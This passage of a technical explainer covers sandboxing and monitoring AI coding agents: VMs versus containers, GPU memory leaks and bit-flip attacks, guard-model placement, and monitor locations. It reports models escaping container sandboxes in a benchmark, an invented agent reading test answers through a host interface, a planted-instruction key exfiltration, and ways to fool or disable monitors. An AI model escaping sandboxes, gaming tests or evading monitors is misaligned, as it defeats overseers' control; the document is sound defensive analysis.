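- **Equivalence:** a program in the virtual machine behaves as it would on the real one, apart from timing and the amount of memory and other resources available.
- **Resource control:** the hypervisor decides on every allocation, and no program can reach resources it has not been given.
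- **Efficiency:** harmless instructions run directly on the processor, without the hypervisor stepping in.

A simulator that works through every instruction in software can satisfy the first two conditions but fails the third.

Popek and Goldberg also proved a condition under which all three are possible. They called an instruction sensitive if it changes the machine's resources or if its result depends on the machine's real state. A hypervisor can be built if the processor stops and hands over control whenever an unprivileged program tries a sensitive instruction. The hypervisor can then run the guest kernel without privileges and step in exactly when necessary.

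For decades the processors in ordinary PCs did not meet this condition. If an unprivileged program tried to switch off interrupts with one instruction, the processor ignored that part of the request. A guest kernel would have carried on as though interrupts were off, and the processor would not have alerted the hypervisor. Developers worked around this by altering the guest's code, until Intel and AMD added a separate processor mode for guests.

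Resource control is close to Anderson's requirement that an access check always be invoked. Firecracker gives up some equivalence to keep the hypervisor small. Firecracker has no BIOS, the program that starts a normal PC, and could not run Windows without significant changes.

A virtual machine runs less efficiently inside another virtual machine. This arrangement is common because the servers companies rent from cloud providers are usually virtual machines already. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ParaCell* that only the provider's hypervisor can use the processor's virtualisation features directly, so whenever the inner machine pauses, control passes to the provider's hypervisor, then to the customer's, and back the same way. They cite measurements in which this cut the throughput of disk- and network-heavy programs by a factor of up to 4.3 and more than doubled container start-up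 time.

### What the boundaries cost

gVisor and Firecracker have both changed since their original papers were published, so the table puts the figures from Young and colleagues and from Agache and colleagues beside newer ones. The newer start-up times come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025). *Caging the Agents* (2026) provides the newer gVisor figures, from a healthcare deployment, and Wu and colleagues provide the newer memory figure.

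| Cost | 2019–2020 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an ordinary container | 1.01 s, including removal | 0.57 s |
| Starting a gVisor container | 1.12 s, including removal | 0.68 s |
| Starting a Firecracker microVM | under 0.125 s, without a container | 2.4 s, with a container |
| File access in gVisor | opening a file: 216 times slower | reading in sequence: 20–40% slower |
| Network in gVisor | large downloads: 2.8 times slower | 2–5 ms per new connection |
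| Extra memory for a virtual machine | 3 MB (Firecracker), 131 MB (QEMU) | 23% on average, from allocating in large pages |

The columns measure different things, so they do not show how much each product has improved. Amazon timed the start of a stripped-down kernel, while Moore and Zenla timed everything up to a running container, so the twentyfold difference between their Firecracker figures does not mean that Firecracker has become slower. Moore and Zenla also work for Edera, which sells a competing hypervisor, and they give the start-up time of Docker, the most widely used container software, as 0.57 seconds in their evaluation but 0.38 in their summary. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) measured the start-up time of runc, the program that actually starts a container, at 44 milliseconds inside a virtual machine with one virtual processor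 and over 60 with several. Much of Docker's half-second therefore probably goes to the software around runc.

An operator can avoid start-up delays by keeping spare machines running. The number of spares needed is the rate of new requests multiplied by the start-up time. At eight requests a second, a start-up time of 0.125 seconds requires one spare, and 2.4 seconds requires about 19.

Memory overhead matters most for small programs. Lambda's smallest functions used 128 MB, so a server with a terabyte of memory could hold about 8,000 of them with Firecracker's overhead and about 4,000 with QEMU's. Neither overhead includes the guest kernel's memory, which comes out of the 128 MB. Confidential VMs have far more overhead. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) measured about 2 GB of extra memory for each one.

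Coding agents also use memory unevenly. Wu and colleagues cite peaks of up to 15.4 times the average within a second or two. Hypervisors tend to allocate memory in pages of 2 MB instead of 4 KB, which speeds up the long address lookups. When Wu and colleagues recorded Claude Code fixing software bugs, the large pages used 23 per cent more memory on average than small ones would have.

Whether a slowdown matters depends on what the agent is doing. In the healthcare deployment, the agents mostly waited 0.5 to 3 seconds for a model to answer, so 5 milliseconds per connection made no practical difference. Delays add up more when an agent runs a test suite that opens thousands of files. Young and colleagues measured 518 microseconds to open and close a file through the Gofer, compared with 2.4 in an ordinary container. At those rates, 10,000 files would take about 5.2 seconds instead of 0.02.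 Files in the Sentry's own memory took 28 microseconds, so copying the project there first would remove most of the delay.

Some of gVisor's performance overhead is permanent. gVisor's *Performance Guide* distinguishes structural overhead, which comes from having a second kernel, from the overhead of code that its developers have not yet optimised. A gVisor (2021) post about the Chinese company Ant's use of the software classes the overhead of intercepting system calls as structural, so developers can reduce it but not eliminate it.

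Isolation can also stop ordinary tools from working. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of everyday capabilities on five microVM sandboxes for coding agents. Two sandboxes, including the one the paper introduces, passed 19 tests, and the other three passed 12. Developers whose tools fail inside a sandbox have a reason to run the agent outside it.

### Evidence from escapes

The best measurements of whether AI models can break out of isolation are for containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, describes 18 tasks. In each task, the model's container had a known weakness, either a configuration mistake or software missing security updates, and the model had to read a file outside the container. The containers ran inside virtual machines, so a model that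 escaped its container was still enclosed.

In the first round, the best models succeeded in about half of all attempts, but never on the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. Within two months of publication, the researchers tested newer models with a larger budget, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task. The results show that an operator cannot assume a model will miss a configuration mistake or an old flaw. They do not measure the chance of escape from a correctly configured, up-to-date container, because all of the weaknesses were already known and nobody was watching for an attack.

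In the longer runs, models sometimes crashed their own sandbox while attacking it, and attacks on the kernel typically brought down the whole virtual machine. Anything else running on that kernel, including a supervisor, would have stopped too, even though the escape failed.

Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the program does not need.

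Virtual machines have had flaws too. Moore and Zenla point to published attacks on Firecracker and on Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine. These attacks exploited operations that the virtual machine forwards to the host kernel. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable in its products, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it wrote itself. This is one company's experience, but it is unsurprising, because the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp are older than the proxy and many more people have attacked and repaired them.

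Nobody has tested all these defences against the same attacks. A July review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), sorts 39 papers into 17 categories. Five of the papers propose ways to isolate an agent and six propose finer rules for what it may access, but none compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Each tests its own defence against attacks its authors chose. A company therefore can't look up whether putting its test runner in a microVM would stop more attacks than writing a stricter list of permitted actions, or how much it would gain from doing both.

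The review also found that designers of new defences do not use the evidence on how existing ones fail. One study it covers tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands published by developers and found that 69 to 98.6 per cent could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. None of the isolation papers tested its own system against those bypasses. Rashidi acknowledges that his search was not exhaustive and that he infers the gaps from missing citations and comparisons, so some of the missing work may exist.

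### What a shared processor reveals

Two unconnected programs can still affect each other's speed. Many processors run two threads on each core at once, and the threads compete for the core's cache, a small, fast memory. A program that times its own work can infer which memory the other program has been using, and sometimes work out a secret such as an encryption key. In attacks like Spectre, the processor executes instructions ahead of time and then discards the results, but traces of the data remain in the cache. A hypervisor alone does not stop such leaks, because they occur in hardware that both virtual machines use.

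For this reason Amazon switched off the second thread on its Firecracker machines and advised operators not to let guests share files or identical pages of memory. Core scheduling, a milder remedy available in Linux, lets two tasks share a core only if the operator has put them in the same trusted group, so one of the core's threads sits idle whenever the group has no other task to run. The lost performance depends on the mix of programs. A dedicated host has no other tenants, but the customer pays for the whole machine even when it is idle. Moore and Zenla put Amazon's cheapest complete server at over $4 an hour and its smallest virtual machine at under one cent, although the two are very different in size. A dedicated host also doesn't separate an agent from a supervisor on the same machine.

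### Is a virtual machine always safer than a container?

If everything else is equal, a virtual machine is usually the stronger boundary, since an adversary has less shared code to attack. In practice the rest is seldom equal, because a sandbox is useful only if it has some connection to the outside. Compare two sandboxes for the test runner:

| | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | shared with the host | its own |
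| Mounted folders | a copy of the project | the developer's home folder, writable |
| Sockets (communication channels) to the host | one, to the supervisor | one to the supervisor, one to the hypervisor's management interface |
| What the adversary still needs to read the policy file | a flaw in the host kernel or the supervisor | nothing |

The virtual machine is worse here, even if its hypervisor has no flaws. If the policy file is in the home folder, the adversary can open it. If it is elsewhere, the adversary can attach the disk that holds it through the management interface, which is designed to create and alter virtual machines.

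Mistakes of this kind are common enough to have shaped the research. In Marchand and colleagues' benchmark, the easiest escapes included those through writable host folders and through access to the software that manages containers. Some models also escaped in a way the researchers had not intended, by logging in to the surrounding virtual machine with its factory-default credentials. The researchers then replaced the default keys and turned off passwords. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with an invented case, in which an agent in a security test finds that its container can reach the host's management interface and uses it to read the answers without doing any of the tasks.

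Designers can limit the number of attachments. *Tracekit Box* uses vsock, a Firecracker feature that lets the host choose which channels the guest gets. Anthropic's desktop product Cowork runs the agent's code in a full virtual machine that can see only two folders on the host, the one the user selected and a settings folder. Anthropic assumes that a misbehaving model could damage anything in the selected folder, so it lets folders be read-only, or writable without permission to delete. A link inside the folder can point to a file outside it, so the software has to follow the link before checking the path.

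The list of attachments is a security policy, and people make mistakes when writing policies. According to Rashidi, every enforcement mechanism in his review depends on the policy being correct, and none addresses what happens when it is too permissive. For the coding assistant, an operator would probably gain more from removing a management socket from the sandbox than from replacing its container with a virtual machine. Once the socket is gone, the virtual machine is worth the overhead, particularly if the sandbox runs code from strangers.

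Some attachments are hard to remove, such as the GPU that an inference server needs. But Firecracker's developers deleted the GPU driver from the code they started with to keep the program small.

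## Sharing a GPU

Processes, containers and virtual machines limit what a program can do on the main processor, but much of that protection does not extend to the GPU. To multiply two matrices, the coding assistant's inference server copies them into the GPU's own memory and uses the GPU's driver to queue a short program there. Applications launch many such programs, for example one for each layer of a neural network (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024, *LeftoverLocals*).

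The GPU has its own page tables, which its driver maintains. The CPU's page tables, which protect each process's memory from other processes, do not cover the GPU's memory. The GPU also has its own scheduler, so a control group that limits a container's CPU time does not limit its GPU time. Like the network cards that transfer the KV cache, the GPU can read and write the host's memory directly. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits this access to the areas of memory that the host has opened to the GPU.

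Every container that uses the GPU sends commands to the GPU's driver, much of which runs inside the host's kernel with full privileges. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU software on 30 September. Of these, 98 were in the display driver, including its kernel layer, and NVIDIA rated 63 of the 98 as high severity. An adversary who exploits such a flaw from inside a container may gain control of the host.

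### What each method divides

**Time-slicing** lets programs take turns using the whole GPU. Each program's data stays in GPU memory between turns, as the technical blog ssup2 notes, and no program has a reserved share of that memory. Nebuly's *Partitioning modes comparison* rates the isolation as "None". This rating is fair for speed and faults but too low for memory, because the page tables still keep programs' address spaces separate.

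Sources differ on how long one program uses the GPU before another gets a turn. *GPU Concurrency* (Searles, 2021) describes a system that interrupts programs to switch between them. Sorensen and Khlaaf write that GPUs generally finish one application's short program before starting another's. According to ssup2, the GPU completes everything an application has submitted before switching to another.

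NVIDIA's **Multi-Process Service (MPS)** runs work from several applications on one GPU at the same time. According to OLCF (2021), the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge in the US, NVIDIA's Volta generation added hardware memory isolation and raised the limit from 16 applications to 48. The operator can cap each application's share of the arithmetic units. However, Searles lists no guarantee of memory bandwidth and no isolation of errors, so one application's fault can stop the others.

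**Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)** divides the chip into up to seven partitions. According to NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide*, each partition has its own arithmetic units, cache banks, memory controllers and connecting paths. A heavy workload in one partition therefore cannot slow down the others.

**Virtual GPUs** give each virtual machine what looks like its own GPU. A program on the host, the Virtual GPU Manager, connects the virtual GPUs to the real card, so it is exposed to every guest. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes a flaw through which a malicious guest might run code in the manager. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists another flaw that affected the ordinary Linux driver, the driver inside the guest and the manager, so adding a virtual GPU would not have protected an operator from it.

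**Whole-device assignment** gives one virtual machine an entire GPU. The driver runs in the guest's kernel, so a driver flaw exposes the guest before the host.

| Method | Compute | Memory | Cache | Faults | What stays common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | in turns | separate addresses, no reserved share | shared | shared | the whole card, the driver, the host |
| MPS | simultaneous, with optional caps | separate addresses, shared bandwidth | shared | shared | the whole card, the driver, the host |
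| MIG | divided | divided | divided | separate | the card's power and host link, the driver, the host |
| Virtual GPU | in turns, or a MIG partition | fixed share | shared without MIG | card-wide faults shared without MIG | the card, the Virtual GPU Manager, the host |
| Whole device | undivided | undivided | undivided | separate | the hypervisor and the host |

None of these methods hides data from the host's operator, which requires the encrypted modes of newer GPUs.

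### Data left in GPU memory

Each group of arithmetic units in a GPU has a small, fast working area called local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf found that GPUs from several makers did not clear it between programs, so a program could read what the last one had left, even across processes and containers. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has about 5.5 MB of local memory (84 × 64 KB), and each reading could leak all of it. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, 181 MB leaked per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision. The reconstruction worked only for models whose weights the attacker could obtain.

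The leak affected GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and some from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm reported that their products were not affected, although earlier research had found similar leaks on NVIDIA cards. Apple fixed it in newer chips, while Qualcomm and Imagination released updates.

Operators have to decide whether to turn on AMD's fix. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that clears leftover data and stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU. AMD expects the mode to slow down shared GPUs and leaves it off by default. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes the same kind of mode for a second leak, through the GPU's registers. An operator who has installed the updates but not turned on the mode may still be exposed to both leaks.

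If a guard model (a language model used as a classifier) runs on an affected GPU, another program on that GPU might read the prompts and answers the guard is screening. An adversary who controls the main model has already seen those texts, but could still learn the guard's intermediate values, which might help in finding wording that the guard misses. Reading leftover data would not let the adversary change the guard's verdict.

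### Flipped bits

GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, has been known in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. The attack caused only eight flips, but a single flip could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy by 56 to 80 per cent.

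Flipping one bit can do so much damage because part of each 16-bit floating-point number is an exponent. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶. A weight of 0.25 becomes 16,384, so large that the values the model adds to it barely affect the sum.

Three attacks from early 2026, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, used bit flips to alter the GPU's page tables, which removes the separation between programs' memory. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPUBreach could then take over the host, even with the IOMMU on, by corrupting the driver's data in memory the GPU was allowed to access. According to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, GPUBreach also cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to zero by changing one branch in NVIDIA's mathematics library. This change damages every model that relies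 on the altered code, and checking the models' weights would not reveal it.

NVIDIA had recommended error correction, which stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards, it repairs one flipped bit in a group of 16 bytes and detects two, but may miss three. That was enough while attacks produced few flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) with error correction off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. At such rates, two or three flips sometimes fall in the same group. With error correction on, the A6000 had an unrepairable error about once an hour, and the researchers also gained full control of the host from an unprivileged program.

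On these cards, an unrepairable error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it, and a reset can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. An attacker who resumed after each reset could keep the card, and any guard running on it, out of service for up to 20 of every 80 minutes. Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine the error to the program that triggered it.

The GPUThor tests produced no bit flips in cards with HBM, the stacked memory used in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, or in the newer GDDR6 cards tested. Large models mostly run on HBM, so these attacks are a greater concern for small models on workstation cards. Guard models are often small enough to run on those cards.

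A driver update cannot fully fix a hardware weakness. OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, passes on NVIDIA's advice to combine error correction with the IOMMU, prefer data-centre cards where security matters most, review who shares each GPU, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. NVIDIA maintains that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host, but GPUBreach and GPUThor both reached the host with the IOMMU on, although GPUThor needed a rare undetected triple bit flip. An operator should therefore not rely on the IOMMU to block that route.

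The tools that monitor GPU errors can fail too. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders crash DCGM Exporter, NVIDIA's program for publishing GPU health data, and possibly slow AI workloads on the same host. Researchers found the program exposed to the internet on more than 2,000 servers, about a quarter of which also exposed the vulnerable function.

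A silent bit flip in a guard's weights may be worse than a crash, after which the service can fail closed. The guard may keep answering but give wrong verdicts, and a test of whether it is running won't detect this. To check for such errors, the operator can regularly send it prompts for which the right verdict is known. GPUHammer's accuracy figures come from image models, so they do not show how much one flip would harm a guard with billions of parameters.

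Leftover data and flipped bits are a threat only if an adversary can run programs on the GPU. The assistant's ordinary users can only send text, but an adversary could run programs if the operator gives the sandbox access to the GPU, lets another tenant use it, or loses control of the inference server.

### The software that gives containers a GPU

A container cannot use a GPU until software on the host adds the driver's files and devices to it. For NVIDIA cards, the Container Toolkit does this, and it works with the host's privileges. NVIDIA has repeatedly had to repair flaws that could let a container reach the host:

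- AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a flaw in versions up to 1.16.1 that could give a specially crafted container image access to the host's files.
- Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) describes one in versions up to 1.17.7 that could give a container administrator rights on the host. It scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and version 1.17.8 fixed it.
- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives a score of 8.5 to a flaw in versions up to 1.19.0 that could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* names 1.19.1 as the repaired version and offers no adequate workaround.

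The flaws from AVID and Lutra Security are of the same type. The toolkit checks something and uses it a moment later, and an attacker can change it in between.

If the main model and the guard run in two containers on one host, an adversary who uses such a flaw to escape the main model's container can tamper with the guard. Giving the guard its own GPU partition, or a different GPU in the same server, does not prevent this because the flaw is in the host's software. Running the two in separate virtual machines, each with its own assigned GPU, does help because each virtual machine has its own toolkit and driver.

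### Where to put an 8-billion-parameter guard

Suppose the coding assistant's main model has 14 billion parameters and runs on an 80 GB data-centre GPU. The company wants to add an 8-billion-parameter guard model to screen every tool call. At 2 bytes per parameter, the main model's weights take 28 GB and the guard's take 16 GB. Suppose also that the main model needs 4 GB for working memory and the guard needs 4 GB for its cache and working memory.

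Without the guard, the main model has 80 − 28 − 4 = 48 GB for its KV cache. With the guard on the same GPU, it has 48 − 16 − 4 = 28 GB. If the main model has 48 layers and stores 4 KB per token in each, a token takes up 192 KB and a session of 8,000 tokens about 1.6 GB. Adding the guard therefore reduces the number of sessions the GPU can hold from 30 to 17. The guard occupies a quarter of the GPU's memory but reduces the main model's cache by more than 40 per cent, because the main model's weights still need the same amount of memory.

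The two models also compete for compute. Reading a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the main model reads an 8,000-token prompt in 0.56 seconds, and the guard checks a tool call with 1,000 tokens of context in 0.04 seconds. Now ten developers send long prompts just before a tool call reaches the guard, which gives the main model 5.6 seconds of work. The guard's delay depends on how the GPU takes turns:

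- If the two models alternate evenly, the check takes 0.08 seconds.
- If the guard has to wait for one prompt to finish, it takes up to 0.60 seconds.
- If the guard has to wait for everything already submitted, it takes 5.64 seconds.

If the service waits one second for the guard and then fails open, the longest delay lets the tool call through unscreened. Ordinary long prompts are enough to cause that delay. The operator can reduce the risk by feeding long prompts to the GPU in pieces, or by using MPS to cap the main model's share of compute. Neither adds capacity, and OLCF warns that a fully used GPU cannot give faster answers.

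A partition makes the guard's speed independent of the main model's load, but NVIDIA's 80 GB cards support only certain partition sizes. The guard fits in a 20 GB partition with two sevenths of the compute, where a check takes 0.14 seconds. The largest partition that fits beside it has 40 GB and four sevenths of the compute. In that partition, the main model has 40 − 28 − 4 = 8 GB for cache, enough for five sessions, and takes about a second to read a long prompt.

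| | Same GPU | Partition | Separate GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's cache | 28 GB (17 sessions) | 8 GB (5 sessions) | 48 GB (30 sessions) |
| Guard's check during the burst | 0.08 to 5.64 s | 0.14 s | 0.04 s, plus sending the text |
| GPUs needed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sessions per GPU | 17 | 5 | 15 |
| Shared failure points | memory, compute, GPU resets, driver, host | card, driver, host | driver and host, if in the same server |

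A separate guard GPU is slightly more expensive than sharing when it serves only one main model, but it would be idle most of the time, so several main models can use the same guard. With four main models, five GPUs hold 120 sessions, an average of 24 per GPU. If each session needs a check every ten seconds, the guard gets 12 requests a second and can handle 25. If the guard failed, all four models would be affected, so the company might add a second guard GPU. Even then, the six GPUs would average 20 sessions each, more than the 17 in the shared arrangement.

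A company with only one GPU has a reason to share it, provided that tool calls fail closed when the guard responds late. With several GPUs, a guard on its own GPU costs less per session and is better protected, especially in a different server, where it doesn't share the main model's driver or host. The guard could also run on a cheaper workstation card. The A5000 has enough memory, but it had more bit flips per gigabyte than any other card in the GPUThor tests, so only the guard should run on it.

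These choices work for a guard that reads text, because text is easy to send to another machine. But a monitor that reads the main model's internal activations needs access to values on the main model's GPU.

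## Where a monitor can run and what it can see from there

Suppose someone plants instructions in one of the coding assistant's project files. The assistant reads the file, then writes a test that opens a deployment key (a password for changing the company's live systems) and uploads it to an outside address, and the sandbox runs the test. A monitor might catch this in the model's activations, the file access, the outgoing traffic or the conversation text, but it can't see all four from any single place in the system.

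Operators can put a monitor in seven places, from the inference server itself to a separate machine.

### Inside the inference server

Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the 14-billion-parameter main model has 5,120 activations per token in each layer, scoring a token takes about 10,000 arithmetic operations, compared with about 28 billion for the model itself. A probe therefore needs almost no extra computing resources, whereas the 8-billion-parameter guard filled a quarter of a GPU's memory.

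AI companies already use probes in products. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reported in 2025 that the Japanese firm Rakuten was using them to find personal information in messages to its AI agents. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It found that existing probe designs had trouble with long prompts, and that pairing a probe with a language model used as a classifier gave the best accuracy for the money. Its findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini.

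Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar combination, in which a check that needs little computation covers all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The whole system, including its probes, needed 40 times less computation than Anthropic's baseline classifier. Anthropic also lists probes among the defences for its agent products.

A probe has to run in the inference server or receive a copy of the activations from it. Activations stay in the GPU's memory only briefly before the server overwrites them, and only the server's code keeps track of where they are and when a layer has finished. If the operator splits inference between a prefill server and a decode server, the activations for the prompt are on the first and those for the answer are on the second, so a probe that covers both needs to run in two places.

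Sending a copy of the activations to another machine is feasible for one layer but takes a lot of bandwidth for all 48. At two bytes per number, each token has 10 KB of activations per layer, or 480 KB in total. The main model in the previous section's example reads an 8,000-token prompt in 0.56 seconds.

| What the server sends | For an 8,000-token prompt | Rate while the model reads |
|---|---|---|
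| The text | 32 KB | 0.5 Mbit/s |
| Activations from one layer | about 80 MB | 1.2 Gbit/s |
| Activations from all 48 layers | 3.9 GB | 56 Gbit/s |
| One two-byte score per token | 16 KB | 0.2 Mbit/s |

A copy of the activations from all layers is about two and a half times the size of the KV cache for the same session. Copying takes much less bandwidth while the model generates text. If 30 sessions each produce 50 tokens a second, one layer's activations total about 15 MB a second.

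Copying activations to a probe on a separate machine gives limited protection, even when the copying is affordable. It keeps the probe's weights and output away from the inference server, but an adversary who controls that server can send activations recorded during a harmless request instead. The receiving machine could detect this by running the same text through its own copy of the model and comparing the activations, allowing for small numerical differences between GPUs. Checking one request in a hundred would add about 1 per cent to the computing bill. It would also put the model's weights on a second machine, where someone could steal them.

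Most operators will probably run the probe inside the server and send out only the scores. There, the probe can stop the model before a tool call leaves the server. In the example, it might react when the model reads the planted text or starts writing the upload. The probe receives no information about what the test does once the test is running.

Some filters run inside the agent's process instead, as part of the code that carries out the model's tool calls. NVIDIA argues that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor have valuable guardrails of this kind, but that an agent with full access is then policing itself. NVIDIA is promoting an alternative, but its argument is consistent with what Li and colleagues found in their experiments. The argument applies less to a probe on a separate inference server, because code that takes over the agent's process can switch off a filter in that process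 but would also have to break into the inference server to reach the probe.

### A process or container beside the agent

Companies already run monitors called endpoint detection and response (EDR) on employees' computers and on servers. The sensor is a separate program on the same operating system as the software it monitors, and it receives notifications from the kernel when programs start, open files or make network connections. In the example, the sensor would detect that the test runner opened the deployment key and then connected to an unfamiliar address. These events would not show that a planted instruction caused them, and a legitimate deployment script might do much the same thing.

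Some sensors can have the kernel block an action, while others receive a report only after the action has happened, which is too late to stop an upload that takes a fraction of a second. An adversary who takes over the kernel can disable either kind of sensor or feed it false events, and an administrator account is often enough to do this.

An operator can also put the monitor in a neighbouring container. Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines, lets containers in one group share a network address and, optionally, folders. A monitor in such a group usually works as a proxy. It can read and block the traffic that network rules route through it, and read any logs the agent's container writes to a shared folder. It normally cannot observe the agent's other files or the programs the agent starts, so it collects less information than an endpoint sensor.

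Running the monitor in a separate container protects it from an adversary who controls only the agent's container. That adversary cannot simply stop the monitor, as they might if the agent and monitor ran under one account, but both containers still depend on the same kernel. The monitor may also miss some traffic, such as direct memory transfers of KV caches, and a container with permission to change the container group's network rules can route its own traffic around the monitor.

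### A supervisor in its own runtime: OpenShell

Besides the sandbox and the supervisor, NVIDIA's OpenShell has a gateway, which creates and deletes sandboxes and stores their policies. According to NVIDIA (2026), a fourth component, the policy prover, uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within the limit the organisation has set.

The component lists do not include a separate broker. NVIDIA uses "broker" to describe one of the gateway's jobs, passing requests between parts of the platform. When an agent needs a password for an outside service, the supervisor acts as the intermediary between the agent and the service.

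Here is what happens when the coding assistant's test runner downloads a package:

1. The gateway starts a sandbox. The supervisor starts before the agent, connects to the gateway, proves its identity and fetches the policy.
2. The supervisor restricts files and system calls, then starts the agent as a child process with few privileges.
3. The test runner opens a connection. A proxy intercepts it and identifies the program that opened it.
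4. The proxy asks the policy engine whether this program may use this destination and port. If no rule allows it, the proxy blocks the connection and logs the attempt.
5. If the operator has turned on decryption for the site, the proxy also checks the type and path of each web request.
6. If the request needs a password, the supervisor inserts it after these checks.

The agent sends model calls by a different route, to a special internal address. OpenShell removes any credentials the sandbox supplied, adds the operator's own and forwards the call to the model the operator chose. This happens before the policy check in step 4.

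The planted test would fail at step 4 if its destination were not on the list. If the destination were a site the agent may read from but not write to, step 5 would stop the upload, provided the operator had turned on decryption. None of these steps would stop an upload to a site the policy lets the agent write to. The supervisor can identify which program is sending a request and where the request is going, but not what the developer asked for.

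In NVIDIA's design, file and process rules are fixed when the sandbox starts, but operators can change network rules and model routing while it runs. NVIDIA says that a supervisor that cannot refresh its settings keeps the last ones that worked. The agent therefore stays restricted if the gateway connection is lost, but a permission the operator has just withdrawn may remain in force until the connection returns. An adversary who takes over the gateway can do much more than one who only cuts the connection, because the gateway delivers network rules and credentials to every supervisor.

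How well the supervisor is protected depends on where it runs, and newer descriptions differ on where that is. NVIDIA's October 2026 article describes it as running "completely separate to the sandbox", but in a deployment described by the open-source project Open Data Hub, it runs inside each sandbox's container, from a read-only image. The read-only image prevents the agent from replacing the supervisor's program file, but it would not protect the running supervisor from an adversary who took over the kernel.

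An operator should check whether the supervisor and the agent share a kernel in the installed version. If they do, a kernel flaw that the agent can exploit also exposes the supervisor and the passwords it holds. Airlock, the design by Abdollahi and colleagues, avoids this by running each in its own virtual machine.

NVIDIA tested part of the system in ten half-hour sessions and two lasting two hours, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. Agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository, while an AI reviewer made 416 decisions on proposed changes to the policy and wrongly approved one. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

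The result supports putting a fixed check behind an AI reviewer, because even one wrong approval in 416 would have opened the repository. But NVIDIA ran the experiment itself, and the reported result covers policy changes, not how well the supervisor withstands an attack on its kernel.

Trend Micro, which sells its own security products, objects that OpenShell controls what an agent can execute but does not inspect what agents tell each other. Its example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. This objection is partly out of date, because NVIDIA's *OpenShell* now includes MCP among the kinds of traffic the supervisor can check. The supervisor can allow a read and block a write through the same service, but these rules do not determine whether a permitted message from another agent contains a planted instruction.

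### Looking into a virtual machine from the hypervisor

Moving an agent into a virtual machine can hide its activity from monitoring software the company already has. Anthropic reports that corporate security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked why their endpoint software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. That software ran on the host and got its events from the host's kernel, but when a program in the guest starts or opens a file on the guest's disk, the guest's kernel handles it. On the host, all of this activity appears to come from a single hypervisor process.

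To address this, Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs from Cowork afterwards, in a standard format called OTLP. The company acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. The logs can help an investigator discover that an agent uploaded a deployment key, but only after the key has leaked. They also contain only the events that Cowork's software records, whereas an endpoint sensor collects its own data. Anthropic advises others who build similar products to plan early for this conversation.

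A sensor inside the guest would provide the missing detail, but anyone who took over the guest's kernel could turn it off. Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum described the same tradeoff in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), where monitors on the computer itself could see attacks well but were easy to disable, while monitors on the network were safer but saw less. They proposed running the monitor outside the virtual machine and letting it read the guest's memory and processor state through the hypervisor, which they called virtual machine introspection. Their prototype, Livewire, watched a Linux guest on a modified version of VMware's hypervisor.

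The hypervisor can read all of the guest's memory, but only as raw bytes, not as the processes, files and user accounts that the guest's kernel builds out of them. Peter Chen and Brian Noble named this problem the semantic gap in 2001.

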